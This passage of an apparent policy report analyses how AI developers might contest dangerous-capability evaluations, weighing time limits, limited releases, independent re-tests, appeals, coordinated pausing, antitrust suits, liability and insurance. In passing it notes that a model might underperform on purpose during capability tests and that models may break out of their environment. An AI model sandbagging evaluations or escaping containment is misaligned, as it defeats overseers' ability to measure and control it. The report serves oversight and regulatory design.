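| Coordinated pause | Cuts losses to rivals | Proposed; a lawsuit alleges that companies agreed to one |
| Liability for harm | Raises D, the expected damages | Under general law; AI-specific bills only proposed |
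| Compulsory insurance | Raises the cost of releasing a risky model | No, only proposed |

### Shortening the wait

If safeguards take six weeks to build and the developer first tests the model on the planned launch date, the release slips by six weeks. Testing four weeks earlier, during training, cuts the delay to two weeks. This reduces the lost profit from $750 million to $250 million and raises the minimum chance of success that would justify contesting the evaluation from 16 to 48 per cent.

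An early test looks for precursor capabilities, simpler skills that should appear before the dangerous one. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain that this assumes the dangerous skill is impossible without the precursor, and that the precursor appears early enough in training to leave room for a test before the dangerous skill emerges. They argue that nobody can yet justify either assumption rigorously, because both skills might appear together or after a sudden jump. If an early test finds a precursor, the developer has reason to start building safeguards, but a reassuring result shouldn't replace the final test. Early testing also gives a developer that dislikes the result more time to prepare a dispute.

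A time limit on the review caps T. The 30-day limit in the US framework would cost the hypothetical developer at most about $540 million. But evaluators who run out of time may approve a model they haven't finished testing, which is one explanation for the drug withdrawals described earlier. The developer can also use up the review time. In an earlier example, a slow connection stretched a cyber evaluation to 50 days, so a 30-day limit would have expired before it finished. The clock should start only when the evaluators have the access they need, and stop if they lose it.

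The rule also has to specify what happens if the deadline passes before the test is finished. If the model then goes on general sale, the developer gains by obstructing the test. If it stays off the market indefinitely, the evaluator has no reason to hurry. One fixed extension, with a limited release in the meantime, would avoid both problems.

A limited release lets the developer sell to approved customers while it fixes the model, as OpenAI did with 20 partners for GPT-5.6. This suits dangers that depend on who uses the model, such as help with biological weapons. It helps much less when the model may break out of its environment, since that can happen with one customer or none, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Officials who choose the customers might favour companies they like, and a developer might approve nearly everyone who applies. Published criteria and a maximum number of users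 would limit both risks.

### Fixing the rules before the result

In the hypothetical trial described at the start, the confidence interval for the model's effect on novices ran from about minus 5 to plus 35 percentage points. Suppose the safety framework counts an improvement of 20 points as meaningful. If a model crosses the threshold unless the trial excludes an improvement that large, this model crosses it, because 20 is inside the interval. If the trial must first show that the model helps at all, the model doesn't cross, because the interval also includes zero. A developer that can choose between these rules after seeing the data will be able to make a reasonable case for the second.

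Publishing the rule before the test removes that argument. Barnett and Thiergart would go further and require the developer to publish and justify every important assumption, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. For a test of an existing model, they list three:

- The evaluators have considered all the relevant ways in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test task would also fail the real, more complex one.
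- The evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability.

One proposal would let regulators stop development if a developer doesn't adequately justify its assumptions, even when the test found nothing alarming. The developer would then have to justify a reassuring result as thoroughly as it would dispute an alarming one.

Developers may be unable to defend some of these assumptions now. Barnett and Thiergart say it is unclear how anyone could show that tests had elicited the full capabilities of a model that acts autonomously, partly because the model might underperform on purpose. A regulator that applied their rule strictly could halt most frontier development, which would give developers a strong incentive to weaken the rule. Under a milder version, an unjustified assumption would lead to closer monitoring or a limited release, and only an alarming result could lead to a halt.

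The test questions would have to stay secret, since developers could train a model on them, but evaluators could deposit them with an independent body that could later confirm nobody had changed them. Even a general description of the questions would help a developer prepare a model for the test, so evaluators would need new questions for each model, which would make testing more expensive.

California lets a company loosen the thresholds in its safety framework and publish the new text up to 30 days later. If the law instead required 60 days' notice, loosening a threshold would not shorten a six-week delay, because the delay would end before the new threshold took effect. Anthropic changed its theft standard in May 2025, about a week before a release, and under a 60-day rule that change would have come too late for the release. But companies that find it hard to loosen a threshold later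 may set a lax or vague one at the start, and a mistaken threshold would stay in force for two months. An independent reviewer could approve urgent corrections sooner.

A clear statutory power makes it harder to argue that the regulator lacked authority to act. The government's unusual use of export controls against Fable 5 gave Anthropic an argument unrelated to the model's safety. The FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Frontier Act Section by Section*, 2026). The bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is still rewriting it, so these terms may change.

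A statute also gives lawyers more words to dispute. The FRONTIER Act uses "imminent", the word that would have made Anthropic's draft bill hard to apply to a capability test. The requirement is probably easier to meet in the FRONTIER Act because an official, rather than a court, makes the finding, but a developer could still challenge the finding by disputing imminence. The AI Kill Switch Act that Representative Ted Lieu plans to push for would set an even higher threshold. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would let the government order a shutdown when AI systems cause certain catastrophic incidents. That is too late for a release decision. A threshold based on measured ability and missing safeguards would fit the available evidence better.

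### Findings, re-tests and appeals

A developer with a good objection needs to know what to disprove. A useful written finding would include the test, the result, the threshold, the remaining uncertainty and what the developer must do to end the restriction. Anthropic received none of this information in June. Such a finding takes time to write. A detailed account of a jailbreak could also help attackers, so the regulator might give the developer a confidential version and publish a shorter one.

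The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary respond to urgent cases by issuing provisional orders after only a preliminary determination. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, reports that provisional orders could lapse after about 45 days and that final ones would generally last up to 90 days and be renewable. A 45-day order would cost the hypothetical developer about $800 million, slightly more than the original six-week delay. The expiry date stops a weak finding from keeping a model off the market indefinitely, but an official could still impose the whole loss before the evidence is complete.

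An independent re-test could settle many factual disputes sooner. The second team should use different tasks, because a faulty task will probably give the same wrong result twice. The developer shouldn't choose the team and should get only one re-test, because otherwise it could keep repeating the test until chance produces a low score. The FRONTIER Act would license independent organisations to assess very large developers' frameworks and risk monitoring (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The Frontier Act*, 2026). These organisations could also carry out re-tests if enough of them employ the right specialists.

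How the two results are combined matters as much as who produces them. In the earlier example, with a threshold of 50 and a standard deviation of 5 points, a single re-test cleared a model whose true level was 55 in 16 per cent of cases. If the regulator instead averages the re-test with the first score, a model that the first test flagged is cleared only about 3 per cent of the time. But averaging also makes it harder for a developer to overturn a mistaken flag. For a wrongly flagged model with a true level of 45, the chance of being cleared falls from 84 to 67 per cent.

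Developers also need a way to appeal, because a re-test can't settle whether the regulator followed the law or used a sensible threshold. The most important term is whether the model stays restricted during the appeal. If the developer can sell it freely, each week the appeal lasts is worth $125 million. An appeal that costs the developer $120 million, including the value of lost trust, would then pay for itself within a week, even if the developer was certain to lose. If the restrictions stay in place, a developer gains nothing from a hopeless appeal, and one with a good case wants a quick decision.

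The regulator would then have little reason to hurry, so the appeal body needs its own deadline, perhaps ten working days. Deadlines in other fields are much longer. On 1 December, Congress passed a bill on environmental permits that sets 150-day limits on judicial review, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026). A developer that releases a model every two months would release at least two more in that time. Ten days is too short for a full trial, though, so the appeal body would need technical staff and would have to decide mainly on the written finding and the two test results. It would sometimes be wrong, but a court could still hear the case later.

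### The six-week example with a limited release and a re-test

Suppose a bad result leads to a two-week limited release to approved customers while an independent team repeats the test. If the model passes the re-test, it goes on general sale. If the re-test confirms the bad result, the limited release continues for another four weeks while the developer adds safeguards. The approved customers account for half of the revenue at stake, so the developer loses $62.5 million a week instead of $125 million. Contesting the result still costs $20 million directly and $100 million in lost trust.

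In the earlier example, a test flagged 18 of 100 models, nine correctly and nine by mistake. If the re-test is equally accurate and its errors are independent, it confirms about eight of the correct results and about one of the mistaken ones, so only about 10 per cent of confirmed results are wrong. The last column of the table shows how often a perfect reviewer would overturn a result.

| When the developer contests | Profit saved by winning at once | Break-even chance | Chance that the result is wrong |
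|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no rule, six-week wait | $750m | 16% | 50% |
| New rules, before the re-test | $150m | 80% | 50% |
| New rules, after the re-test confirms the result | $250m | 48% | 10% |

Contesting is easily worthwhile under the old rule but not at either stage under the new ones. The second row is low because the re-test would clear a wrongly flagged model nine times in ten anyway, so winning earlier avoids only two weeks of delay and a small chance of four more.

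The design needs both the re-test and the limited release. Without the limited release, the break-even chance before the re-test would be 40 per cent, and contesting would still be worthwhile. If half of the developer's revenue depended on the new model instead of a fifth, the break-even chance before the re-test would fall to 32 per cent, so the developer might contest even with both parts in place.

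The rules also increase the number of dangerous models released. Among 100 models, the original test missed one dangerous model, and the re-test wrongly clears about one more. Averaging the scores would reduce the number wrongly cleared. All nine correctly flagged models would also be available to the approved customers for at least two weeks. For an ability that could cause mass deaths, a regulator might reasonably refuse any release before the re-test and accept that more developers will contest the result.

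### Making rivals wait too

A rule that delayed every developer's release would remove most of the losses to rivals described earlier. If the hypothetical developer lost customers worth 1 per cent of its revenue for a year, the six-week delay would cost it another $325 million, and the break-even chance would fall from 16 to 11 per cent.

Setting the same threshold for all firms only partly achieves this, because the first developer to cross it waits alone while its rivals continue until they cross it too. Gaps in the law have a similar effect. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. A rival that reached the same ability with less computing power would therefore face no federal delay.

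Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a stronger arrangement in 2023, called coordinated pausing. When one developer's model fails a set of dangerous-capability tests, the other developers are told and pause related work until adequate precautions exist. One false alarm could therefore halt related work across the industry. If five developers each test a safe model and each test has a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 41 per cent. Requiring an independent re-test to confirm any failure would reduce that chance to about 5 per cent. Even then, all five companies would have a reason to dispute the same finding, and together they could put far more pressure on an evaluator than one could.

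Competition law is the other obstacle. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to improve products more slowly could qualify. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of making such an agreement (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). The plaintiffs say that Dario Amodei proposed it in his September essay and that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly accepted it the same day. They also allege that company representatives had been meeting regularly since July.

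The subscribers, whose prices didn't rise, argue that people pay for continuing improvements, so slower improvement at the same price amounts to an overcharge. They want an injunction and triple damages. If ten million people paid $20 a month and a slowdown made the service worth 5 per cent less, a year's damages would be $120 million, or $360 million after tripling. That is slightly more than the $325 million the hypothetical developer would save by keeping its customers.

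The case looks difficult to prove. The plaintiffs concede in their complaint that no effect on products had appeared yet. Agreeing with an essay is different from promising to slow down, and the specific step Altman promised to match was access for outside evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models ten days after the essay. The plaintiffs might cite Anthropic's November training delay, but other companies don't appear to have joined it, so it looks like an individual decision. The alleged private meetings could matter more, depending on what the companies discussed there.

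The suit was still at an early stage in the latest reports. SpaceXAI tried to leave the joint case and move its part to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). A judge refused to separate the company from the case, according to a 16 November report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). Neither report mentions a ruling on whether an illegal agreement existed. The court had scheduled the first case conference for 23 December.

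Officials treat sharing safety information differently from agreeing on the pace of AI development. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that exchanging details of vulnerabilities, misuse or incidents resembles sharing information about cyber threats, which US agencies said in 2014 was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Discussions about release dates, training investment or the pace of progress are riskier. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance how it views a planned collaboration, and has considered new guidance. But these statements would bind only the government's enforcement decisions, so subscribers could still sue.

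The companies disagree about whether they need an antitrust exemption. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that safety cooperation didn't require one, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. The same article reports a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would let companies share information about a few serious dangers, including loss of control and biological threats. As described, the bill doesn't cover a joint pause. Senators also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he would be "deeply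 suspicious" of requests for an exemption, because he thinks AI companies want barriers against new competitors.

The safest route is a pause required by law. The plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), or to a company slowing down by itself, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*. Under a statute, the regulator could order each developer separately to stop, so the companies would never have to discuss their release dates with each other. Amodei's proposal for a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would work roughly this way. It would still leave out developers beyond the law's reach, and a mistaken order would delay everyone it covered.

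### Liability and insurance

Developers also face lawsuits for going too fast. On 12 November, nonprofits sued five of them in a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI that can escape human control (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). Liability for actual harm, by contrast, makes a miss expensive for the company that released the model. In the cost condition, it raises D, the expected damages, which reduces the value of winning a contest. Two bills that Crowell & Moring describe, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents.

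The threat of liability weakens when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, more than the $750 million the hypothetical developer would save by avoiding the delay, so full liability would make a contest pointless. If the developer could pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt, its expected cost would be only $100 million. The break-even chance would then be 18 per cent, barely higher than with no liability.

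Liability can also discourage testing. If a model harmed people, their lawyers would use an alarming internal test result as evidence that the company knew of the danger, so managers might prefer not to run the test or not to record the result. A law could prevent this by requiring the tests, or by treating a failure to run them as evidence of carelessness.

Compulsory insurance would make the developer pay for part of the risk before the release instead of years later. If an insurer charged $150 million more to cover a model that had crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards, winning the contest would be worth $600 million instead of $750 million, and the developer would need a 20 per cent chance of winning to break even, up from 16 per cent. The insurer would also want to find errors that developers don't contest, because it would have to pay if a test had missed a dangerous ability.

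But an insured developer bears less of the cost of an accident, so it may become less careful unless its premium depends closely on its conduct. Insurers also have few past losses to base premiums on, and would probably cap their cover or exclude catastrophes. Insurance is therefore more likely to work for break-ins by AI agents, which have already happened several times, than for the biological attacks that many thresholds are meant to prevent.
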